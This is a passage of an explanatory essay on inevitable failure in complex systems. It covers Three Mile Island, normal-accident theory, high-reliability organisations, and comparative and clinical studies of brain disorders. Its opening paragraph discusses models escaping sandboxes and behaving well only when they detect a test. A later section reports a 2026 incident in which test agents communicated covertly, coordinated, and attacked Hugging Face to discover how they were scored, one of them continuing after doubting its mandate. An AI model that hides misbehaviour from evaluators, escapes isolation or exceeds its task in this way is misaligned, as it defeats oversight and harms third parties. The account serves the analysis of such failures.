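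This problem is most serious for tests of dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model breaks out of a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems, in a third of test scenarios, and its successor does so in only one in fifty. The successor may have learned to stay within the limits or to recognise tests. If it stays in the sandbox only when it detects signs of a test, its failure rate in ordinary work could be much higher than one in fifty. Researchers cannot rule this out just by checking whether the model's output mentions a test, because a model can detect signs of one without mentioning them.

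## Accident investigations and the theory of normal accidents

Accident investigations start from failures that took people by surprise, whereas tests of AI models mostly cover failures that someone thought to look for. The investigation of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania led to a well-known theory of unavoidable failure. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, however good their parts and operators are. A government commission had asked Perrow to help investigate the meltdown, and according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, the reports convinced him that the problem had deeper causes than faulty machines or careless operators.

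### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's theory depends on two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage, so a fault in either stage can disrupt the other. A system is tightly coupled if it has little slack to absorb a disturbance. Its steps must follow a fixed order and cannot be delayed, and few of its parts have substitutes.

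Small failures occur in every system, and safeguards deal with most of them. But as Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, two or more failures can combine to defeat the safeguards and confuse the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the damage spreads.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear interactions** | Most manufacturing, post offices | Dams, railways |
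| **Complex interactions** | Universities, research firms | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |

Perrow considers systems most vulnerable when their parts interact in unexpected ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part quickly spreads to others. Nuclear plants have both properties. A dam is tightly coupled and can fail disastrously, but engineers can understand why. Unexpected interactions are common in a university, but its parts are loosely coupled, so a colleague can teach the class if a lecturer falls ill.

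### Three Mile Island step by step

The accident began 36 seconds after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the reactor was running at 97% of full power.

1. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, so the generators could no longer carry enough heat away from the reactor. The turbine shut down automatically within two seconds.
2. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water. An operator missed two warning lights, one of them under a maintenance tag.
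3. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped.
4. A light in the control room indicated that the power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed that the valve had shut.
5. No instrument showed how much water covered the reactor's core. The operators relied on the level in a connected tank, which was high, and cut back the emergency cooling water, as their training had taught them to do.

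Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* reports that the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Coolant equal to more than a third of the system's capacity escaped in the first 100 minutes, and over half of the core melted.

The interaction was hard to foresee because steam in the reactor pushed water into the tank, which kept the reading high while the reactor was losing water. The system was also tightly coupled, since a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown and the operators could not pause it while they worked out what was wrong. But for more than two hours, they could have stopped the leak by closing a backup valve. The accident is therefore better evidence for interactive complexity than for a disturbance that spreads too fast for people to respond.

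It is also unclear whether this accident was unavoidable. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, points out that a relief valve had stuck open at an Ohio reactor in 1977, and that an inspector who raised concerns was told not to get involved. Three Mile Island was also violating its licence by running with the backup valves closed. Perrow agreed that the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but argued that even a careful company would eventually have had one, which a single accident at a careless company cannot show.

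### Inevitable but rare

Perrow distinguishes system accidents, which come from unexpected interactions, from the much more common accidents in which a part simply fails. System accidents are "normal" because they come from the design, but they may still be very rare. Suppose each plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a system accident each year. A single plant then has a 0.3% chance of an accident over 30 years, but 400 plants have a 70% chance of at least one.

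In the terms used for the proofs, this is an existence claim that some combination of small failures will defeat the safeguards of designs with both properties, not a growth claim about size. Perrow considers unexpected interactions unlikely even in a system with many parts, if the parts are linked linearly. More connections can also help, because overlapping links may offer other routes around a failure.

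Size can still matter indirectly. Perrow argues that American power companies took a small, safe reactor design from the navy and enlarged it to an unsafe size to save money. Canada's reactors are reportedly more forgiving but much less efficient. The danger is therefore partly a trade-off, since engineers can loosen the coupling or simplify the interactions if they give up some efficiency or savings.

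In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook describes transport, healthcare and power generation as unavoidably hazardous, much as the Faustian bargain theories describe the brain. But he adds that layers of defence usually work, and that a catastrophe requires several small failures at once. A system that is always hazardous, whether or not it is a brain, therefore need not fail often.

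### Safeguards that add interactions

Two alarms that each miss 1% of fires will both miss only one fire in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but more if a single fault, such as a power cut, can disable both. Every safeguard is also another part that can interact with the rest of the system. At Three Mile Island, the light that misled the operators about the relief valve was a recent addition meant to improve safety.

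The political scientist Scott Sagan gives another example in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook what was probably a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off a sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in aircraft armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them on the runway.

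### Organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. In their research on these high-reliability organisations, they emphasised constant training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level.

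It also challenged one of Perrow's arguments. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the top, while interactive complexity needs decisions by the people closest to the problem, and Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both. On aircraft carriers, senior officers were in charge during routine work, but authority passed to whoever had the relevant expertise when the pace increased, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

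However, one would also expect a good record over a few decades if accidents were inevitable but rare. The researchers chose organisations for their past reliability, just as accident investigators study systems because they failed.

Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. The absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to favour the high-reliability theory, but he found many near misses. Organisations often failed to learn from them because safety competed with other interests, such as keeping up production. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. A supporter of the high-reliability theory could reply that the safeguards had worked every time, and near misses alone cannot show whether skill or luck prevented a disaster.

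### Can accidents refute the theory?

Critics object that complexity and coupling are hard to measure before an accident, which makes the theory hard to refute. Perrow placed systems on a chart by judgement, and if a system can be reclassified after a good outcome, that outcome is little evidence against the theory. For example, when computer failures at the start of 2000 did not spread, Perrow credited repairs made beforehand but also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

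People can also interpret the same accident differently. Perrow did not count the Chernobyl explosion or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. Yet *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) presents Chernobyl as confirming the theory.

Measuring both properties in advance would allow a fairer test. Perrow cites a study of chemical plants by Wolf and Berniker that did so and supported the theory. Engineers can also use the idea of system accidents without accepting that they are inevitable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes an approach called systems safety, which also covers accidents where every part works as intended. Engineers look for dangerous states of the whole system, then redesign the system to remove those states or add controls that return it to normal.

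Accident reports can show that a mechanism occurs but not how often, partly because, as Perrow notes, investigators rarely examine plants that had the same conditions but no accident. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, is a partial exception. Afterward, the US government looked for similar releases in the United States and found 17 in 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but none had coincided with the other conditions that made Bhopal so deadly, such as the wind direction and a large population nearby.

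### From single models to groups of agents

Bianchi and colleagues applied the theory to AI in 2023. They judged AI systems to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected several models. Their evidence of complexity included the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3, although a large number of parts does not by itself meet Perrow's definition. They also suggested ways to keep coupling loose, such as having the driver confirm each operation in a car controlled through a language model.

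Developers now often connect many agents, which are AI models that take actions to carry out tasks. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) argues that harmful behaviour could spread faster among tightly coupled agents, much as infections spread faster in crowded populations. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) develops scenarios involving electricity grids and social welfare. Both papers describe what could happen and do not measure how often it does. *EAIR* (2026) cites a study that observed group failures such as conformity and deference to authority and found that safeguards on individual agents did not prevent them.

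Agents can also fail when no other agent is involved. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) reports that harmless errors in an agent's surroundings can trigger unsafe behaviour, regardless of the model's size or developer. This fits Hägele and colleagues' suggestion that AI failures may come to resemble industrial accidents, but it does not support the claim that failures grow with scale. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) presents eleven case studies from two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make live agents fail. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the number of cases is weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

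### The July 2026 agent incident

In July 2026 OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test to tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any model. One stuck agent noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store and left a request for help there.

Two staff members of METR, an independent AI evaluator, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research investigated what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. The agents wrongly believed that a scorer would check their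 methods as well as their answers, so the attack could not have improved their results. The investigators used other AI agents to analyse most of the records, and warn that some errors probably remain.

The connection between agents made the attack much more effective. Agents divided up the work and reached goals that Wijk and colleagues think none could have reached alone. One agent paused because the attack seemed to go beyond its task, then continued when another messaged it to go ahead. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, over 90% took part. But most of the agents in the test never used the board, and some of those that found it refused to join. The agents needed only one shared channel, so the incident did not depend on dense connections.

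Training may explain why the agents used that channel. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI believes the habit carried over from training in which agents were allowed to work together. The main model, an internal research model, accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model of comparable size, accounted for about 5%. Training may therefore have mattered more than size, but the comparison is weak without knowing how many agents of each kind took the test. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate training, so this explanation depends on OpenAI's own analysis.

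The isolation was also weak. The software store let agents install programs without contacting public sites directly, which was partly a safeguard, but it also gave them a place to leave messages. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in the same test. It also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, likewise argue that known methods would have prevented the attack, but expect that more capable agents will require better methods.

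The three explanations are compatible. Training made the agents likely to seek help and persist, the shared store connected them, and weak safeguards let the attack continue. OpenAI's technical report calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but nobody has published a count of similar tests that ended without trouble. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their models during testing. The problem is therefore not unique to OpenAI, but these cases don't establish how often it occurs.

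The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) classes the incident as a normal accident in Perrow's sense. The unexpected interactions fit, but Perrow's purest cases involve no serious mistakes, and OpenAI had several warnings. One of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a run of the same test and advised that the run did not need to stop. Although the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours, people had about six weeks to act on the first warning. The incident looks more like the pattern that *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes, in which organisations gradually drift towards failure even while they follow their safety procedures.

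## Comparisons of brain disorders across species and in human evolution

Perrow's theory is about how the parts of a system interact, but a simpler argument for unavoidable failure needs only their number. If each of N parts fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each part independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, the chance that at least one is faulty is 0.1% for a thousand parts, 63% for a million and 99.995% for ten million. By this reasoning, a brain with 86 billion neurons is almost certain to contain a faulty one.

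The formula describes the failure of a whole system only if one bad part can bring it down, and a faulty neuron rarely matters. For the formula to support the claim that larger systems are more likely to fail, p must also stay the same as the system grows. If a system has ten times as many parts and each is ten times as reliable, the chance of a failure hardly changes.

Cancer is a good test of the formula because the descendants of a single cancerous cell can kill an animal. Zoos also keep records of how thousands of animals, from frogs to elephants, died.

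### Cancer in large animals

Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017, *Peto's Paradox*), but the two species have fairly similar risks of cancer. If each cell independently had the same chance of becoming cancerous in both species, and 1% of mice developed cancer, then 99.996% of people would too, even without counting their longer lives. The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out this mismatch in 1977, and biologists call it Peto's paradox.

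Within a species, extra cells do seem to add to the risk of cancer. Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, points out that taller people get more cancer, and *Cancer risk across mammals* notes that the same is true of larger dogs. Defences against cancer vary little within a species but may differ greatly between species such as elephants and mice.

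A small improvement in defences against cancer can offset a huge increase in the number of cells, because a cell usually needs several mutations to become cancerous. If each mutation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a given cell, a species whose cells need one more mutation has a thousandth of the risk per cell, which would cancel out the difference in cell number between a mouse and a human. Elephants' defences include about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying.

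In *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (2023, with a later journal version in 2024), Compton, Harris and colleagues analysed 16,049 autopsies from 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. The share of animals with a tumour, benign or malignant, rose by about 2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in body weight. For malignant tumours alone, the rise was clear only after the researchers adjusted for length of pregnancy, because species with longer pregnancies had less cancer. Many species were far from the trend. Ferrets had tumours in 63% of autopsies, while the much heavier common porpoises had them in fewer than 1.3%.

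*No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data on 263 species from this project with a different statistical method and found that malignant tumours became more common with size in all four groups. It estimates that among birds and mammals, a species 1,000 times as heavy as another has about 2.4 times as many malignancies. If p stayed the same and the risk was small, the heavier species would have nearly 1,000 times as many.

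Butler and colleagues also estimated how fast each species' ancestors had changed in size. Birds and mammals with a history of fast change had fewer malignancies than others of the same weight, perhaps because selection had improved their defences as their ancestors grew larger. In the Asian elephant, this history was associated with a 56% reduction in the predicted malignancy rate, to about the level of an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger. In a small fruit bat, the reduction was only 12%.

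In a reply, *Paradoxical indeed*, Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) objected that a modest rise in cancer risk does not resolve the paradox, because Peto had expected risk to rise in line with the number of cells. They also criticised the measure of evolutionary change for treating lineages that shrank the same way as lineages that grew, since a small animal may have inherited strong defences from large ancestors.

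The size of the effect remains uncertain. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed seven sets of records with methods that better account for small samples. Larger mammals had slightly more malignant tumours but slightly fewer deaths from cancer. A tumour may need to grow larger to kill a large animal, or zoos may take better care of larger animals. Estimates for single species are also uncertain, and Compton and colleagues cite malignancy rates for Asian elephants that range from 0.4% to 14.6%.

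The formula with a fixed p fails however these disagreements are resolved. Large animals must have a far lower risk per cell than small ones, so selection has offset most, though perhaps not all, of the risk that comes with having more cells.

The same may not be true of brains. Adult neurons rarely divide, so most cannot become cancerous. Selection may also have had too little time to compensate for the growth of the human brain, which roughly tripled in size over about three million years. And selection has little effect on diseases that begin after people have had children.

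### Epilepsy and dementia in other animals

Epilepsy is probably the easiest brain disorder to compare across species, because a convulsion looks much the same in a dog as in a person. *Dogs as a Natural Animal Model of Epilepsy* estimates that 0.6 to 0.75% of the general dog population has epilepsy, similar to the human figure. *Exploring the pathogenesis of canine epilepsy using a systems genetics method* gives a wider range of 0.5 to 5% for dogs and reports that nearly 50 million people have epilepsy, or about 0.6% of the world's population.

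A human cortex has about 30 times as many neurons as a dog's, according to counts by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues. If every cortical neuron had the same small, independent chance of starting epilepsy, and 0.7% of dogs had the disease, about 19% of people would have it.

Baboons have far fewer cortical neurons than people, yet Charles Szabó and colleagues found that about a quarter of the baboons in a research colony in Texas had had a seizure.

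| Animal | Neurons in the cortex | Epilepsy or seizures |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | About 0.5 billion | 0.6 to 0.75% have epilepsy |
| Baboon (one colony) | About 3 billion | About 25% have had a seizure |
| Human | About 16 billion | About 0.6% have epilepsy |

Much smaller brains can have seizures too. A fruit fly has only about 140,000 neurons, but some flies with a mutation in a single gene have seizures after a sharp knock. One common strain of laboratory mouse convulses when it hears a loud noise.

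None of these figures comes from a study designed to test the effect of brain size, and other differences between species could hide such an effect or imitate one:

- **Diagnosis.** Owners notice convulsions but may miss a seizure in which a dog only stares for a few seconds, and a dog cannot describe a strange sensation. Berendt, Gulløv and colleagues (2008), in *Prevalence and characteristics of epilepsy in the Belgian shepherd variants*, sent questionnaires to the owners of 1,248 Danish dogs, so their count depended partly on what owners saw and remembered. The baboon figure covers any seizure, and one seizure is not necessarily epilepsy.
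- **Lifespan.** Many people first develop epilepsy in old age, after strokes or other brain damage. A dog has only a decade or so in which to develop it.
- **Breeding.** Some dog breeds have much higher rates than dogs in general, probably for genetic reasons. The baboons in the colony were also often related to one another.

A better test would cover dozens of species, as the cancer studies do, and adjust for all these differences. Elephants would be especially informative because they have about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as people. Nearly all of those neurons, though, are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement.

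Research on age-related brain disease is even further from comparing rates across species. In Alzheimer's disease, a protein called amyloid forms plaques between neurons, and another called tau forms tangles inside them. In 2017 Melissa Edler and colleagues found both in old chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of human brains. In 2022 Marissa Vacher and colleagues examined 22 stranded toothed whales, including dolphins, and found Alzheimer's-like changes in three old animals, each from a different species. Some old mouse lemurs, primates whose brains weigh about 2 grams, also develop plaques.

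A large brain is therefore not necessary for this kind of damage. Ordinary mice do not develop plaques, but their amyloid differs slightly from human amyloid and clumps less easily, so their small brains may not be the reason. It is unclear whether the chimpanzees and dolphins had dementia, because nobody had tested their memory over the years before they died. People also live unusually long after they stop having children, which gives plaques and tangles more time to build up.

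### Disorders as the price of the human brain

Schizophrenia is even harder to look for in animals because they cannot report delusions or hallucinations. Several researchers have suggested that it exists only in humans and is a side effect of uniquely human abilities.

In the 1990s the psychiatrist Timothy Crow argued that humans are prone to psychosis because they evolved language. Schizophrenia seemed to be about equally common in very different societies, which suggested an origin in something all humans share. The two halves of the brain also differ more in humans than in other primates, and patients with schizophrenia had weaker connections between the halves. Jonathan Burns, another psychiatrist, put more emphasis on social life. He argued that humans evolved new connections between distant brain regions to understand one another, and that those connections are vulnerable to disruption.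 Both proposed that a useful ability came with a vulnerability, but neither claimed that every large brain must be at risk.

#### Connections that chimpanzees lack

van den Heuvel, Scholtens and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary modifications in human brain connectivity associated with schizophrenia*, tested the idea with brain scans. They used a type of MRI that traces bundles of nerve fibres, and mapped the connections between 114 regions of the cortex in 58 people and 22 chimpanzees. They classed a connection as human-specific if it appeared in at least 60% of the people and none of the chimpanzees. There were 27 of these, and 428 that both species commonly had.

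They then compared 48 patients with schizophrenia and 43 healthy people. The patients' connections were weaker in many places, and the difference was larger on average for human-specific connections than for shared ones. The result held in three other groups of patients. Among the shared connections, those that differed most between humans and chimpanzees also tended to be more affected, but the correlation was only 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

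The researchers found no such pattern in autism, depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or Alzheimer's disease, though some of those groups were small. The Alzheimer's result fits the discovery of plaques and tangles in other species.

The overlap with schizophrenia also depends on how one measures a connection. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found it when they measured how strongly water in the fibres moves in one direction, a rough guide to the fibres' condition, but not when they counted the traced fibres. The scans may also have missed weak connections in chimpanzees. And the overlap does not show that the new connections cause schizophrenia.

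Brain size could still be part of the explanation. As a brain grows, distant regions need longer connections to communicate, and these take more energy and material to build and maintain. Van den Heuvel and colleagues suggest that large brains may therefore depend on relatively few long connections, so damage to one does more harm. Size would then make brains more vulnerable, but comparing humans with chimpanzees cannot separate this effect from any harmful effects of language or social life, because the two species differ in all three.

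#### A fast-changing type of neuron

Starr and Fraser (2025), in *A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type*, looked at gene activity for signs that human evolution had harmful side effects. They used existing measurements from more than a million cortical neurons across six species. Common types of neuron generally had more similar gene activity across species than rare types did. This makes sense if a harmful change does more damage in a common type, so that selection removes it faster.

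The chimpanzee lineage fitted this pattern, but the human lineage did not, mainly because gene activity in the most common type of cortical neuron had changed much faster than the neuron's abundance would predict. These neurons carry signals between cortical areas, and other studies have linked them to autism.

Starr and Fraser then looked at 233 genes with strong links to autism. In these neurons, such genes were about four times as likely as others to be less active in humans than in chimpanzees. Diet, age or tissue handling might explain a difference between brain samples, so Starr and Fraser turned to an experiment in which researchers had fused human and chimpanzee stem cells and grown them into clumps of brain tissue. Each cell contained both species' genes under the same conditions, so any difference in activity between them had to come from the DNA.

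Of the 32 autism-linked genes that had changed in the human lineage, 27 were less active in the human version. If the changes had been random, about half should have been less active. Starr and Fraser conclude that natural selection probably favoured lower activity.

They suggest that this brought humans closer to a threshold for autism. For example, losing one of the two copies of the gene *DLG4* can cause autism, and the gene is 2.5 times as active in chimpanzees as in humans. Suppose that normal human activity is 100 and that autism appears below 60. Losing one copy would reduce the gene's activity from 100 to 50 in a human, but only from 250 to 125 in a chimpanzee.

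The threshold is hypothetical, and nobody knows how common autism is in chimpanzees. The ape samples came from only four to seven animals. The benefit of lower activity is also unknown. Lower activity may have slowed the development of children's brains, helped with language, or compensated for a problem that larger brains created. In the last case, a change linked to autism would be part of the solution to a problem of scale rather than a direct result of scale.

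Some of the relevant genetic changes seem too recent for brain size to explain. The 2022 review *Keeping the balance* describes strong selection on one end of the gene *AUTS2* after the ancestors of modern humans separated from those of Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours. Alterations in that part of the gene are associated with autism, but also with intellectual disability and several other conditions.

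### Rival explanations

People with schizophrenia have fewer children on average, and the illness is strongly heritable, so one would expect natural selection to have made its risk genes rare. The idea that schizophrenia is a side effect of human language is only one explanation of why this has not happened.

In *Resolving the paradox of common, harmful, heritable mental disorders*, Keller and Miller (2006) favour mutation-selection balance, in which new harmful mutations arise as fast as selection removes old ones. If a gene acquires a harmful mutation in one of every 100,000 copies per generation, and carriers have 1% fewer children, about one copy in 1,000 will carry such a mutation. Across 5,000 genes that affect the brain, the average person, who has two copies of each, would have about ten.

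This is the many-parts argument applied to genes instead of neurons. Mice and humans both have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so a larger brain does not necessarily offer more targets for mutation. On this account, a person with a much smaller brain could have much the same risk.

In support, Keller and Miller point to higher rates of mental disorder among people with older fathers and among people whose parents are related. Older fathers pass on more new mutations, and children of related parents are more likely to inherit the same harmful mutation from both. Common variants with tiny effects also contribute to schizophrenia. Mutation alone explains these variants less well, but selection against them is weak, so they can become common by chance.

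Another explanation is that the environment has changed. Variants that raise the risk of illness today may have been harmless to people who lived in small groups without cities or modern drugs. Keller and Miller object that harmless variants can drift to any frequency, so if this were true, some severe mental disorders should be very common, and they are not. But the environment does affect risk. In 2004 John McGrath and colleagues found that the rate of new cases of schizophrenia varied more than fivefold between places, which also weakens Crow's assumption that the rate is about the same everywhere. The University of Melbourne's *The evolution of schizophrenia* (2019) describes research suggesting that selection is slowly removing the risk variants while drug abuse, trauma and stress raise the risk.

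The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse proposed a third explanation, the cliff edge. Increasing a trait may be advantageous up to a point, beyond which the trait suddenly becomes harmful. Selection then moves the population towards that point, as long as the gain for the many who stay below it outweighs the loss for the few who exceed it. Mitteroecker and Merola (2024), in *The cliff edge model of the evolution of schizophrenia*, built the first mathematical version and found that very weak selection for the trait would be enough to explain how common schizophrenia is today.

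Nobody has identified the trait, though, so Nesse has put the idea on hold, according to a comment that appears to be his under the blog post *The Evolutionary Genetics of Schizophrenia*. He now prefers an explanation based on what he calls a "wrenching transition". Walking upright was useful enough to spread among human ancestors even though it caused back pain and hernias. The rapid move to a life based on language and culture may have disturbed older brain systems in the same way, and turned harmless gene variants into risky ones.

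These explanations overlap, but each makes a prediction that the others do not.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Mutation-selection balance | New mutations raise risk, with no hidden benefit to people who carry them |
| Changed environment | Rates change when surroundings change, faster than genes can |
| Cliff edge | People just short of the edge do better than average |
| Wrenching transition | Variants that raise risk are older, and variants that lower it are newer |

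The last prediction has some support. Chenxing Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that variants that increase the risk of schizophrenia tend to be older than those that reduce it, and the comment on the blog post cites a 2023 study that found the same. Earlier reports that selection had favoured the risk variants have not held up well, as *The Evolutionary Genetics of Schizophrenia* explains. This is a problem for any simple account in which the variants spread because they made people cleverer or more creative, but less so for the cliff-edge explanation, in which each variant may do about as much good as harm.

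The explanations may also apply to different genes. Mutation-selection balance fits the rare variants that greatly increase the risk of schizophrenia, while a recent transition could explain why many common variants became slightly harmful. Risk caused by a recent transition should fall as selection removes those variants, even if brains stay the same size.

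## Clinical studies of connectivity and brain disorder

Unlike comparisons between species, clinical studies compare brains of about the same size. They can test the part of the claim about dense connections. If dense connections make a brain fail, disease should do most of its damage in the regions with the most connections.

Researchers map connections in living people with diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along a nerve fibre than across it, so a computer can follow the easiest direction from point to point and draw the likely path of a bundle of fibres. With functional MRI, researchers count two regions as connected if they tend to be active at the same time, whether or not fibres join them directly. Both methods treat whole regions as the units of the network and cannot detect single synapses. The hubs on these maps are the regions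 with the most connections.

### Damage at the hubs

In *The hubs of the human connectome*, Crossley, Mechelli and colleagues (2014) scanned 56 healthy people and divided the brain, apart from the cerebellum, into 401 regions of similar size. They found connections between 14.8% of the possible pairs of regions, an average of about 59 per region. The hubs included the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, and the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

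Crossley and colleagues then collected 392 published studies of 26 neurological and psychiatric disorders, with 9,874 patients and 11,502 healthy people. Each study had used MRI to find places where patients had less grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the neurons' cell bodies, than healthy people. They called these places lesions, although a lesion in this sense can be a slight average difference between the two groups. To map disorders in general, they used seven studies of each disorder so that schizophrenia, with 51 studies, would not dominate.

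Lesions lay in regions with a median of 60 connections, compared with 47 for the rest of the brain. In the hubs that connect most heavily to one another, 22.5% of the tissue had lesions, compared with 9.8% elsewhere. The pattern remained when the researchers left out degenerative diseases such as Alzheimer's. It also appeared on a second map of hubs, based on 1,641 studies of healthy people doing mental tasks.

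The evidence for individual disorders is weaker. Lesions had more connections than other tissue in 20 of the 26 disorders, but the difference was statistically clear in only nine, including schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease. Those two mostly affected different hubs. In amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the neurons that control movement, lesions were in regions with fewer connections. The location of hubs is also uncertain. *Meta-connectomic analysis maps consistent, reproducible, and transcriptionally relevant functional connectome hubs* describes considerable disagreement between studies that use functional scans.

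### Why hubs?

Hubs may be more vulnerable than other brain regions because they have more blood flow, use more glucose and have longer connections. A shortage of oxygen or damage to long fibres could therefore hurt them most. They may also be more exposed to diseases that spread through the brain. *Prefrontal connectomics* describes models of degenerative disease in which a harmful agent passes from neuron to neuron, typically starting from a hub.

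Alternatively, hubs may be no more vulnerable than other regions, but damage to them may be more likely to cause noticeable symptoms. Suppose a disease damages one region at random, a fifth of all regions are hubs, and damage causes symptoms 80% of the time in a hub but only 20% of the time elsewhere. Half of the people who see a doctor about their symptoms will then have a damaged hub. In Crossley and colleagues' simulations, deleting the most connected regions first disrupted communication across the brain much faster than deleting regions at random, so it is plausible that hub damage causes symptoms more often.

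Crossley and colleagues think the evidence that damage to hubs has a greater effect on symptoms is stronger than the evidence that hubs are more vulnerable to damage. Scans of patients cannot separate these two explanations, because they leave out people whose damage never caused symptoms. The researchers suggest exposing an animal's whole brain to the same harm, such as a lack of oxygen, and checking whether the hubs are damaged more than other regions.

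A network's fragility depends on how its connections are arranged as well as how many there are. Jalili (2015), in *Resiliency of EEG-Based Brain Functional Networks*, recorded electrical activity from 111 sensors on the scalps of 30 healthy people and linked sensors whose signals rose and fell together. He then rewired each network at random without changing how many links any sensor had. The real networks were more fragile than the rewired ones. In some cases, removing a single sensor from the network reduced its efficiency, a measure of how short its routes are, by 12%. Both versions had the same number of links, so the difference must come from their arrangement. The recordings lasted only three to four minutes, and a correlation between two sensors is weak evidence of a physical connection.

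Jalili also simulated overload, in which each failed unit's load shifts to other units. The real networks again did worse, but the difference disappeared in the densest networks when there was enough spare capacity.

A change in a patient's network may also be a result of the illness, as it is after a stroke, which starts with a blocked or burst blood vessel. Papo and Buldú (2025), in *A complex network perspective on brain disease*, consider it still unclear whether any disorder is truly a "network disease", and whether the brain really behaves as a complex network or is just conveniently described as one. Different arrangements of activity can perform the same function, so some changes in a network may have no effect on the person.

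Papo and Buldú distinguish between diseases that intrude on a healthy system, as a tumour does, and diseases that are states the system itself can enter. Epilepsy is the best-understood example of the second kind.

### How a seizure starts and spreads

A seizure is a period of excessive or synchronised activity in a group of neurons. According to *Epileptic Neuronal Networks*, seizures generally occur in strongly coupled networks when the balance between excitation and inhibition shifts towards excitation. Such a network can have two stable states, normal activity and seizure, much as a canoe can float upright or upside down. A large enough disturbance moves the network from one state to the other, and a change in the tissue can reduce the disturbance needed.

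Seizure activity then travels along the brain's ordinary connections. It may stay in one area or involve both halves of the brain. *Propagation of transient explosive synchronization in a mesoscale mouse brain network model* cites evidence that the same cellular fault can lead to either outcome, depending on the large-scale network. Where a seizure goes depends on both the map of connections and the activity of each region.

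In 2014 Viktor Jirsa and colleagues proposed that seizures take a limited number of mathematical forms. *A taxonomy of seizure dynamotypes* (Saggio, Crisp and colleagues, 2020) explains that this kind of activity can begin in four basic ways and end in four, which gives 16 combinations. In one kind of ending, the bursts come further and further apart until they stop. *Degeneracy in epilepsy* reports that Jirsa and colleagues found similar dynamics in humans, mice and zebrafish.

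Saggio and colleagues looked for these forms in electrical recordings from inside the brains of 120 patients at seven centres. In about 40% of the patients, seizures slowed before they ended. In a larger collection of more than 2,000 seizures, they found evidence of all 16 forms, although they caution that noisy recordings cannot prove which form a seizure takes.

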